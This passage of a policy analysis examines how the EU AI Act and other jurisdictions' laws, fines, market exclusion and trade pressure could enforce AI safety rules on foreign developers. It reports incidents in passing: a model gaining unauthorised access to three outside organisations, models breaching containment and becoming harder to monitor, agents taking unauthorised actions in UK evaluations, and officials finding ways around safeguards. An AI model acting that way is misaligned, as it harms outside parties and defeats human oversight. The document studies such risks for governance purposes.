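All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of open-weight models normally don't need a representative unless the model presents systemic risk.

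According to activemind.legal's *Article 55*, developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that they should evaluate a model before it first reaches the market and protect it adequately against cyberattack. Developers may use their own staff or outsiders for the evaluation, so the Act's text requires less than M1, which required outside evaluation.

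A voluntary code of practice gives developers a standard way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list, but they have the same legal duties and must show in another way that they meet them.

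Researchers disagree about whether compliance in Europe protects people elsewhere, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both positions. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell one model everywhere and, at little cost, write fuller documentation for European customers. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that adapting a model for each market is so expensive that the code becomes a worldwide baseline for developers who sign it. Both can be right, because only some safeguards spread beyond the market that requires them.

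### Fines, access and withdrawal

The EU's duties on AI developers began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power that day to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, gives incomplete or misleading information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access for an evaluation. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

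The fine for refusing access partly addresses a problem that M1 faced. The EU can't force a developer to open its model to foreign examiners, but it can fine the developer for refusing. If the developer's home state forbids such access, the developer has to choose between breaking the law at home and risking a fine in Europe.

Whether the fine is large enough depends on the company's turnover. In the earlier example of a €200 million safeguard and a 50% chance of detection, the penalty had to exceed €400 million. A fine of 3% of turnover exceeds that only if turnover is above about €13 billion. A smaller company that considered only a single fine would do better to skip the safeguard. But the Commission could fine it again or act against the model itself, so this calculation understates the pressure to comply.

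Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The developer may first offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The penalty for ignoring a request is a fine under Article 101, and neither article describes a way for the Commission to switch off a model that a developer runs on servers abroad.

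The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment to the Act, left these powers in place and mainly changed other parts. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that the amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those inside regulated products to August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material.

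Developers have more time to bring older models into compliance. The European Commission (2025) said in an October FAQ that the Act would apply from August 2027 to general-purpose models placed on the market before August 2025. This makes little difference to frontier AI developers, which replace their best models every few months.

### The first enforcement cases

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's firm sells its services as a representative for such developers, so Mätzler handles these requests but also has a commercial interest in them.

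The first serious test involves OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's case concerns the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

The European Commission confirmed the requests in November, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office had asked about every case in which a model breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

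Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By late November, it had announced no fine, restriction or recall under these rules. That month, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check those declarations.

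Four months is too short to show whether the Commission will use its strongest powers. The requests show that a state where a foreign developer deploys its models can make the developer account for an incident abroad, or at least threaten to fine it for a poor answer. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face incident from "a company blog post". Uuk (2026) notes wider criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

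### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the testing incidents, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt. If they are right, the exclusion covers much of the period in which incidents can happen too early to be prevented by refusing to admit the finished model.

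The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems is certainly acting in the real world. But the phrase suggests a planned trial, so it is an awkward description of an accidental escape. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a systemic-risk model as well as its sale and use. A developer with such a model on the EU market may therefore have to explain how it trained and tested that model. This argument doesn't clearly cover a research model that the company never sells.

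The European Commission's *General FAQ* narrows the gap somewhat by extending the Act to models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A hidden model that checks a commercial chatbot's answers would probably be covered, but one that only helps researchers build the next model might not be. This second use worries METR and others who study how AI speeds up its own development.

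### Whether the EU gives way to a home state

The Act has no rule for recognizing foreign regulation of general-purpose models, so an American or Chinese law, however strict, doesn't release a developer from its duties in the EU. The Digital Omnibus added a provision that may relax some requirements for high-risk systems, but only where other EU law protects people at least as well.

If a developer's home regulator has already required a state-of-the-art evaluation, nothing in Article 55 appears to stop the developer from using the same results in Europe. The AI Office would then assess the evidence for itself, which is close to the narrower recognition that M1 could apply to a single evaluation.

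Under the minimum tax, Z can stop other countries from collecting the top-up by collecting it first. The United States can't end the EU's supervision of American developers by regulating them first, though it could make compliance easier for them. The EU therefore puts pressure on the developer without giving the developer's government the same reason to act. A recognition rule would give it that reason, but the EU would have to trust the foreign regulator at least in part.

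### South Korea, China, California and New York

Outside the EU, the laws most relevant to a backstop differ widely in their duties and penalties. The table lists their main terms as adopted.

| Law | Whom it can reach | Main duties | Consequences of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Companies abroad whose conduct affects the Korean market or users | Risk assessment and management for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations; a local representative for large foreign companies | Correction orders; fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000 |
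| China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration if the service could influence public opinion | Technical measures such as blocking, for services from abroad |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Safety plans from the largest developers; incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
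| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers whose models people use or develop in the state | Safety plans and incident reports, much as in California | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

South Korea's law, like the EU's, applies to conduct abroad and gives the government a local representative to contact. But its fine is far too small to influence a frontier AI developer. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million in the EU for a single breach, compared with about $20,000 in South Korea. The Korean government also promised at least a year without fines when the law took effect. Its orders to correct a breach may have more influence on companies that value their reputation there.

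China can exclude a foreign service that ignores its rules, which is the most direct version of M1's threat. But its assessment deals largely with a service's public output, including political content, so a model could pass without anyone testing whether it can escape control. The Measures also exempt companies that don't offer their service to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer that sold a model only abroad would have no obligations under them. As a home-state rule, registration therefore leaves out the foreign customers M1 is meant to protect.

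California's position is unusual because it is home to several of the leading developers. For them, SB 53 is mainly a home-state law, although it also applies to developers headquartered elsewhere. It requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model, which EU rules may not cover, and to send the state summaries. But it doesn't require an outside evaluation or let an official delay a release. New York's law, after amendments that brought it close to California's, has much the same limits.

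Neither South Korea nor China appears to exempt developers because a foreign government already regulates them. California may let developers follow a US federal standard for incident reporting instead of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. This rule covers only one duty and one other government, but it shows that a legislature can recognize another government's rules without giving up its own minimum.

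Different definitions would make wider recognition difficult. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, who found that California's terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in the EU Act. They also found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine several small incidents into one reportable event. A report that satisfies California might lack information the AI Office needs.

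### How many other states could enforce a minimum

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 "middle powers", which they define as places that host no frontier AI developer but influence how people use AI. The sample includes the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Up to 30 July 2026, they looked for provisions on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or abilities, and serious incident reporting.

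Sixteen of the 20 have provisions on at least three of the four subjects, and eleven have some on all four, but only five have more than one provision on each subject. Of all the provisions, 22% are in binding law. Many of the rest are in guidance or national strategies, which a developer can ignore without breaking the law.

Only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. South Korea is also in the sample, so its duty to assess risks apparently doesn't require testing the model itself. Reporting duties exist in more places, but most come from older laws for other sectors. They bind companies that use AI, such as platforms or supervised firms, more often than developers. For example, a bank might have to report an AI failure to its regulator even if the model's developer doesn't.

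Almost all the evaluation bodies in the sample also lack the power to act on what they find. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, recorded 19 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during ten evaluation runs. Such a finding can embarrass a developer or lead it to fix the model, but in a backstop the examiner would also need a way to keep the model off the market.

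The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries using a different method and reached a similar result. It found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Neither study covers military AI, and the count by Schwab and colleagues is a working draft that omits companies' voluntary commitments. More binding laws may follow, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample.

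Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that such laws can do much. Leicht argues that enforcement against frontier AI developers is politically fragile even in the EU, and that states without such a developer should concentrate on how people and companies use AI. The mapping supports Leicht's description of what most of these states do now, but it doesn't show that binding duties on developers would fail, because only the EU has seriously tried them.

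For now, the EU is in nearly the same position as M1 acting alone. Other states may benefit when a developer changes its model to comply in Europe, but they have few powers to take over if the EU stops enforcing. In 2026, 33 countries had the tax backstop in force, and even they gave way to the United States.

### Whether the White House accord would qualify

The United States has no comparable federal law, but it has a voluntary agreement with developers, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January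 2027.

The accord would not qualify under a test like the one for the minimum tax, under which a tax counts only if the country has put it into law and administers it properly. The accord is voluntary, and a company can leave it. Its commitments could still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. That would depend on how the company worded its promise and whether the agency chose to act. The accord also omits some American developers, including Amazon.

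If M1 recognised the accord as a whole, it would be accepting a promise in place of a law, with no agreed way to withdraw recognition if a company broke that promise. Even the exemption for US groups from the backstop had a firmer basis, because the United States could cite minimum taxes that Congress had enacted and the tax authority collected.

The audits could still be useful. M1 might accept an auditor's report on one model if the report met the common test for an outside evaluation. M1 would need to check the auditor's independence and access, and whether the audit covered the model or only the company's procedures. The phrase "internal controls" suggests procedures, at least in part. The AI Office has already published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on the qualifications and independence of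 outside evaluators that could help with this judgment.

Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could start with the company's own rules and switch to the common standards later, but the first reports may be hard to compare. A better sign of progress would be a standard that specifies what the auditor must test and who receives the results.

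SB 53 is currently a stronger candidate than the accord for recognition as a home-state rule because it is law, California's attorney general can sue over a breach, and it applies to several of the developers that M1 would want to regulate. It would still fail a test that required an outside evaluation and an official with the power to delay a release, and Congress could override it. To pass that test, the United States would have to make the audits a legal duty and give an authority the power to act on their results.

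## Whether deployment-market states have enough leverage

The European Union can demand safeguards from a developer based abroad, but the developer will comply only if refusing would hurt it more than complying (reach). The developer's home state will adopt the standard itself only if it prefers that to leaving enforcement to other states (pre-emption). The arrangement will last only if the enforcing states can withstand retaliation from the home state (endurance).

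### A fine worth paying and a ban not worth risking

The tax backstop relies on factories, offices and staff, which a multinational group can move only slowly and at great expense. A developer can switch off an AI service in a country within a day, but its customers remain there, and the enforcing states can threaten the profit it earns from them.

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €10 billion and earns a fifth of it in a coalition of deployment-market states. At a 50% margin, those sales bring in €1 billion of profit in a year. The coalition requires a safeguard that would cost the developer €400 million in the same year. These figures are invented.

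| What the developer does | Cost, € million | Profit left in the coalition, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the safeguard | 400 | 600 |
| Refuses and pays one fine of 3% of turnover | 300 | 700 |
| Refuses and pays two such fines | 600 | 400 |
| Refuses and loses the market for a month | 83 | 917 |
| Refuses and loses the market for a year | 1,000 | 0 |

A developer that expects a single fine will pay it and skip the safeguard. It would risk a year's exclusion only if it thought the chance of being excluded was below 40%. An exclusion would have to last almost five months to cost the developer more than the safeguard, so a short one is a weak threat. The coalition therefore has to convince the developer that it would keep the model out for that long, even while companies in the coalition complained about losing access.

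A higher fine could have the same effect. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026). That law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue, or €600 million in the example, so one fine would be enough. It also requires OpenAI to reduce systemic risks and undergo an independent audit every year. But those duties cover the service Europeans use, not how OpenAI trains its models or secures the ones it keeps for itself.

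Fines under the AI Act are weaker against a fast-growing company, because the Act bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, puts the company's revenue at $4.6 billion in 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A fine in 2026 could therefore reach about $138 million, which is less than Anthropic took in on an average day that quarter. A fine in 2027 could exceed $1 billion. Even that might not be decisive, since Anthropic estimated that its price cuts had lowered revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next.

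The 50% margin in the example could be too low or too high. A developer's loss from leaving a market depends on which costs it can cut, and Anthropic can cut few. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported that the company's September prospectus showed $518 billion of computing commitments that it largely could not cancel. By November its purchase commitments and leases had risen to a total of about $895 billion, according to Sacra. If the developer in the example still had to pay for most of its computing, its margin on the lost sales might be 80%, and a year's exclusion would cost it €1.6 billion.

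On the other hand, Anthropic was short of computing capacity in 2026 and spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter. If a company in that position were excluded from a market, it could drop some of the short-term capacity or use the freed machines to serve customers elsewhere. Exclusion hurts a developer most when it has more capacity than its customers need. That was not true of Anthropic in 2026, but it could become true if demand slowed.

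### How large a coalition would have to be

The example implies a minimum size for the coalition. Exclusion for a year costs the developer more than the safeguard if the coalition's share of its turnover is greater than:

cost of the safeguard ÷ (turnover × margin) = 400 ÷ (10,000 × 50%) = 8%

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's listing documents. A coalition without the United States could threaten at most a third of Anthropic's business. Under the minimum tax, by comparison, the EU alone could reach groups that earn 77% of multinationals' profit.

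But a third is far more than 8%. The EU could pass that threshold alone if it supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue from outside the United States. It produces roughly a quarter of economic output outside the United States, and a larger share excluding China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. On these rough figures, the EU is close to a critical mass by itself, and adding the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea would give it some room for error.

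The threshold also depends on whether the cost of the safeguard grows with the company. An outside evaluation might cost €400 million for a developer of any size. If turnover rose to €60 billion, a coalition with 1.3% of that turnover would be large enough, and a single medium-sized country could have that share. A safeguard that delays every new model costs a larger company more, because it loses more sales by waiting. If the delay always costs 4% of turnover, the coalition needs an 8% share however large the developer becomes.

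User numbers for ChatGPT suggest a similar scale. OpenAI reported about 159 million average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to March 2026. Worldwide, ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Dividing the first figure by the second gives an EU share of about 16%. The true share could be higher because the EU figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT without search, or lower because a monthly count includes occasional users that a weekly count misses.

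Users also give a country less leverage if the developer earns little from them. *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (Southern, 2026) reports that most people on ChatGPT's consumer plans now use languages other than English and that growth is fastest in Africa and Asia. Many countries there have a growing interest in safeguards but bring in less revenue per person than Europe. They would add more legitimacy than bargaining power to a coalition, at least until revenue from advertising or paid plans catches up.

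A government can also act through companies that can't leave quickly. Around 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through distributors such as Amazon and Google, which have staff and data centres across Europe. M1 could order them to stop offering an unevaluated model to customers in its territory. The distributor's role would be similar to that of the local company that X uses to collect the tax, except that the distributor would lose a product rather than pay for its supplier's failure.

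These thresholds describe developers with large sales abroad. A Chinese developer that earns nearly everything at home, or that publishes its weights and sells little, has much less to lose. The tax backstop also reaches Chinese groups poorly.

### Who gave way when access was at stake

Governments have several times made companies choose between changing an AI product and losing a market. Most of the early cases were about privacy, and the demands were easy to meet.

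| Case | What happened | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | The data protection authority restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users on 31 March and returned on 28 April with clearer notices and a way to refuse the use of one's data in training | Mostly OpenAI |
| Ireland and Google's Bard, 2023 | Google postponed the chatbot's EU launch after questions from the Irish regulator and released it in July with more privacy controls | Google |
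| EU and Meta's Llama models, from 2024 | Meta withheld versions that process images from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation | Neither |
| Italy and DeepSeek, January 2025 | The Chinese developer said that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered a block | Neither at first |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February and resumed them in April after changing its privacy practices | DeepSeek |

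Italy is a small part of OpenAI's market, yet OpenAI returned within a month. It probably did so partly because other European regulators might have followed Italy, so the case is as much evidence of the EU's leverage as of Italy's. DeepSeek's different responses in Italy and South Korea also show that a developer may resist one government and satisfy another.

Meta's decision is the best evidence for the opposing view. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that the EU's digital laws have led many companies to refuse to release their models to Europeans. Meta's refusal fits that description, and it did not make the EU repeal anything. But Meta was giving the models away, so staying out cost it less than it would cost a company that charges for every use. Meta also did eventually release its AI assistant in the EU, in March 2025, about nine months after pausing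 the launch.

OpenAI has shown no sign of leaving Europe since the Commission's decision about ChatGPT increased its duties there. On the day of the decision, the company announced that advertisers in Europe could start buying ChatGPT advertisements directly. The timing may be a coincidence, and the new duties apply only from about the end of December 2026, but a company preparing to leave would be unlikely to start selling advertising there.

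The cases show that developers value access, but they don't show how much developers would pay for it, because none of these governments demanded anything as expensive as the €400 million safeguard.

A home state caused the most abrupt loss of access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company said it would have to disable both models for all customers to comply.

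Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest AI models (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with those weaknesses (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

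The home state got the company's full attention within hours, without a coalition, a fine or a long investigation. Customers in Europe and Asia lost access to the models for more than two weeks, and their governments had no part in the decision. H has far more power over a developer on its own territory than M1 can exert by refusing a sale.

### Whether a home state would act first

Under the global minimum tax, a low-tax country has reason to collect the top-up itself, because the money would otherwise go abroad. An AI developer's home state lacks this incentive to evaluate models itself, because it loses no revenue when a deployment-market state does so.

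H can gain by lowering its developers' costs. Suppose those that sell in the coalition's markets spend €400 million a year to meet its requirements, and would spend €300 million if H ran the evaluations and the coalition recognised them. They would save €100 million a year. But a law in H would also bind developers that sell only at home, and if it cost them €150 million a year, H's industry as a whole would lose.

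If developers respond to the coalition by making one model safer for all their customers, people in H also benefit without H passing a law. Successful enforcement abroad can therefore weaken H's reason to regulate, whereas Z has more reason to collect the top-up tax itself when other states are collecting it. If developers apply safeguards only in the coalition's markets, people in H don't get this benefit, and their government has more reason to act.

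A precedent from data protection suggests that recognition can still lead a home state to change its policy. EU law lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate. The Commission had approved only fifteen by 2024, according to *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025). In 2020 the EU Court of Justice struck down the arrangement that covered American companies, largely because of US surveillance. President Biden responded in October 2022 with an order that limited surveillance and gave Europeans a way to complain, and the Commission approved a new arrangement in July 2023.

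The United States thus changed its own rules to spare its companies a foreign restriction, with no revenue at stake. It did so by executive order, which a later president can revoke, and the change placed little burden on the companies. A safety floor would require more, because H would have to burden the developers it wanted to help. The precedent also depended on a recognition rule, and the EU has no such rule for general-purpose AI models.

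The American debate about AI has so far gone mostly the other way. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The prospect of European enforcement did not persuade the new administration to keep an American rule that might have served as a substitute.

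McBride and Thierer, writing that month, described the growing number of foreign rules as a burden on American companies, but they did not conclude that Congress should pass a law to replace them. They argued that binding limits would let other countries catch up or race ahead, and that authoritarian governments would ignore any agreement they signed. They were arguing against treaties, but the argument applies equally to a domestic law adopted to satisfy foreigners. It is weaker against a market condition, since M1 can hold a Chinese developer to the same standard as an American one when both want to sell there.

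They also thought companies were highly unlikely to grant the deep access that monitoring would require. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company may agree to it, but a foreign regulator is in a harder position. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht argues that international instruments can't bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative.

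A home state may also act for its own reasons, as the administration did in June when it issued the order because it saw a danger to national security, not because a foreign regulator had threatened to intervene. A home state with this motive is more likely to require safeguards against risks such as cyberattacks, which would also hit it, than against harms that fall mainly abroad. The motive also makes its safeguards unpredictable. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected the dispute to end within 48 hours and to recur six weeks later. Developers that dislike such surprises might come to prefer a settled law, which would be a domestic route to the first step in the order of rules.

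### Tariff threats and what they changed

The exemption for US groups from the tax backstop followed a threat of retaliatory taxes in section 899. Threats over digital rules have been broader. On 21 February 2025, President Trump told trade officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that burden American technology companies.

On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. The tax had nothing to do with AI safety, but the episode shows that a medium-sized economy may not hold out for long when most of its exports go to one country.

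The EU conceded less. In a joint statement with the United States on 21 August 2025, it agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and promised not to charge network usage fees, but it kept its digital laws. Four days later, Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US Trade Representative's office responded by naming European companies that might face fees or restrictions in the United States. One was the French developer Mistral AI, so Europe's AI industry had become a possible target of retaliation.

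The effect of these threats on AI rules is hard to isolate. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, but European companies had asked for a delay too, and the French and German governments supported one. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August. It has not yet used the strongest of them, perhaps because it is wary of Washington or because it has had them for only a short time.

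Fines under the Digital Services Act are weak evidence that the Commission treats American companies more gently. They had reached €870 million by the end of August 2026, and €550 million of that fell on AliExpress, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba. The evidence is weak because the companies committed different breaches.

The threats carry weight because even a small tariff applies to a large volume of trade. The EU sells roughly €500 billion of goods to the United States each year. If trade did not change, an extra tariff of one percentage point would cost about €5 billion, five times the profit that the developer in the example had at stake. American buyers would pay part of that, and European carmakers and drug companies would pay the rest. Those companies would gain nothing directly from a safer AI model, and they would quickly ask their governments whether the rule was worth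 it.

A coalition's leverage over a developer is therefore a poor guide to its leverage over the developer's government. €1 billion may be enough to change a company's decision, but it is a small sum to a home state that has decided to defend its industry and can choose which of the coalition's exports to target.

### Dependence on foreign models and chips

How much M1 suffers from a ban depends on who else can supply its residents. If only one developer leaves, its customers can switch to a rival that complies, so the developer loses their business and M1 loses little. Many companies already use both OpenAI and Anthropic and switch between them as new models appear, according to Sacra. M1's threat of a ban is therefore much stronger against a single developer than against all of them.

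The advantage shifts to the home state if it cuts off access to all its developers at once. Fortune's report on the June order suggested that foreign customers might move towards domestic models, but that Europe had "no real answer" of its own. Schwab and colleagues find that Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below the computing threshold they use to define the frontier. Closing the gap would be expensive for governments outside the United States and China, and Aaronson observes that most can't match what the leading states and a few wealthy ones are spending.

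Open-weight models weaken the threat, because M1 could run one on servers in its own territory. But users can remove such a model's safeguards, which makes it a poor fallback for a state whose demand for more safety started the dispute.

M1 also needs chips to run any large model. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Aaronson notes that officials may use export controls to pressure other governments to change their behaviour. Trump's threat of August 2025 applied that idea to digital rules. Europe has some leverage too, since the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can produce the most advanced chips. But withholding the machines would hurt Europe's own supply of chips, and a safety dispute over one AI model would have to become very serious before either side cut off the other's supply.

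Such retaliation also hurts H. The June order stopped Anthropic's sales to all customers, including Americans, and Linthicum thought OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions. If a home state regularly used access to its models to pressure other states, foreign customers would start looking for other suppliers. But the damage to H builds up slowly, while M1 is harmed from the first day.

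### What trade law allows

A ban on unevaluated models restricts a product because of how its developer made it, even if the product looks the same to the buyer. The World Trade Organization (WTO) dealt with a similar restriction in the shrimp–turtle case, which India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand brought against the United States. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to use a device that lets sea turtles escape from nets.

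In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country could in principle set such a condition to protect turtles, but it ruled against the United States for applying the condition unfairly. The United States had required every country to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, negotiated seriously with only some of them, and given some more time than others to adapt. It had also turned away shrimp caught by boats that used the device if their country lacked the required law.

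The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective foreign programmes and to admit some shipments from uncertified countries. Malaysia challenged the revised rules and lost in 2001. Meanwhile, several exporting countries, including Thailand, had required the device to keep their access to the American market. Their response is a case of pre-emption without revenue, though the equipment was cheap and the market was far more powerful than the states that supplied it.

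For AI, the ruling supports setting conditions for each model rather than judging each country. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose depends on the home state's certification, so it resembles the part of the American ban that failed. M1 would have a stronger legal case if it admitted any model with an adequate evaluation, whether H's regulator, M1's own institute or a qualified outsider had carried it out.

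M1 would also need a connection to the danger. The Appellate Body noted that the turtles migrated through American waters but did not decide how much of a connection the law requires. For a research model kept on the developer's computers in H, M1 would have to argue that its theft or escape could harm people across the border.

The shrimp ruling concerned goods, but access to a model over the internet is probably a service. A country's duties towards foreign services depend partly on which sectors it has promised to open. The services agreement has exceptions for public order and human life, but governments must apply them without unjustified discrimination. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals, but found that the country had not shown it treated domestic and foreign betting on horse races alike. M1 would face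 the same objection if it exempted its own developers from the evaluation.

The United States might well bring such a complaint, since Aaronson reports that its trade office has already listed AI regulation as a possible distortion of trade. A ruling could take years, and the losing side could keep it from becoming final by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. M1 could therefore block a binding ruling against its ban, but H could also block one against any tariffs it imposes in return.
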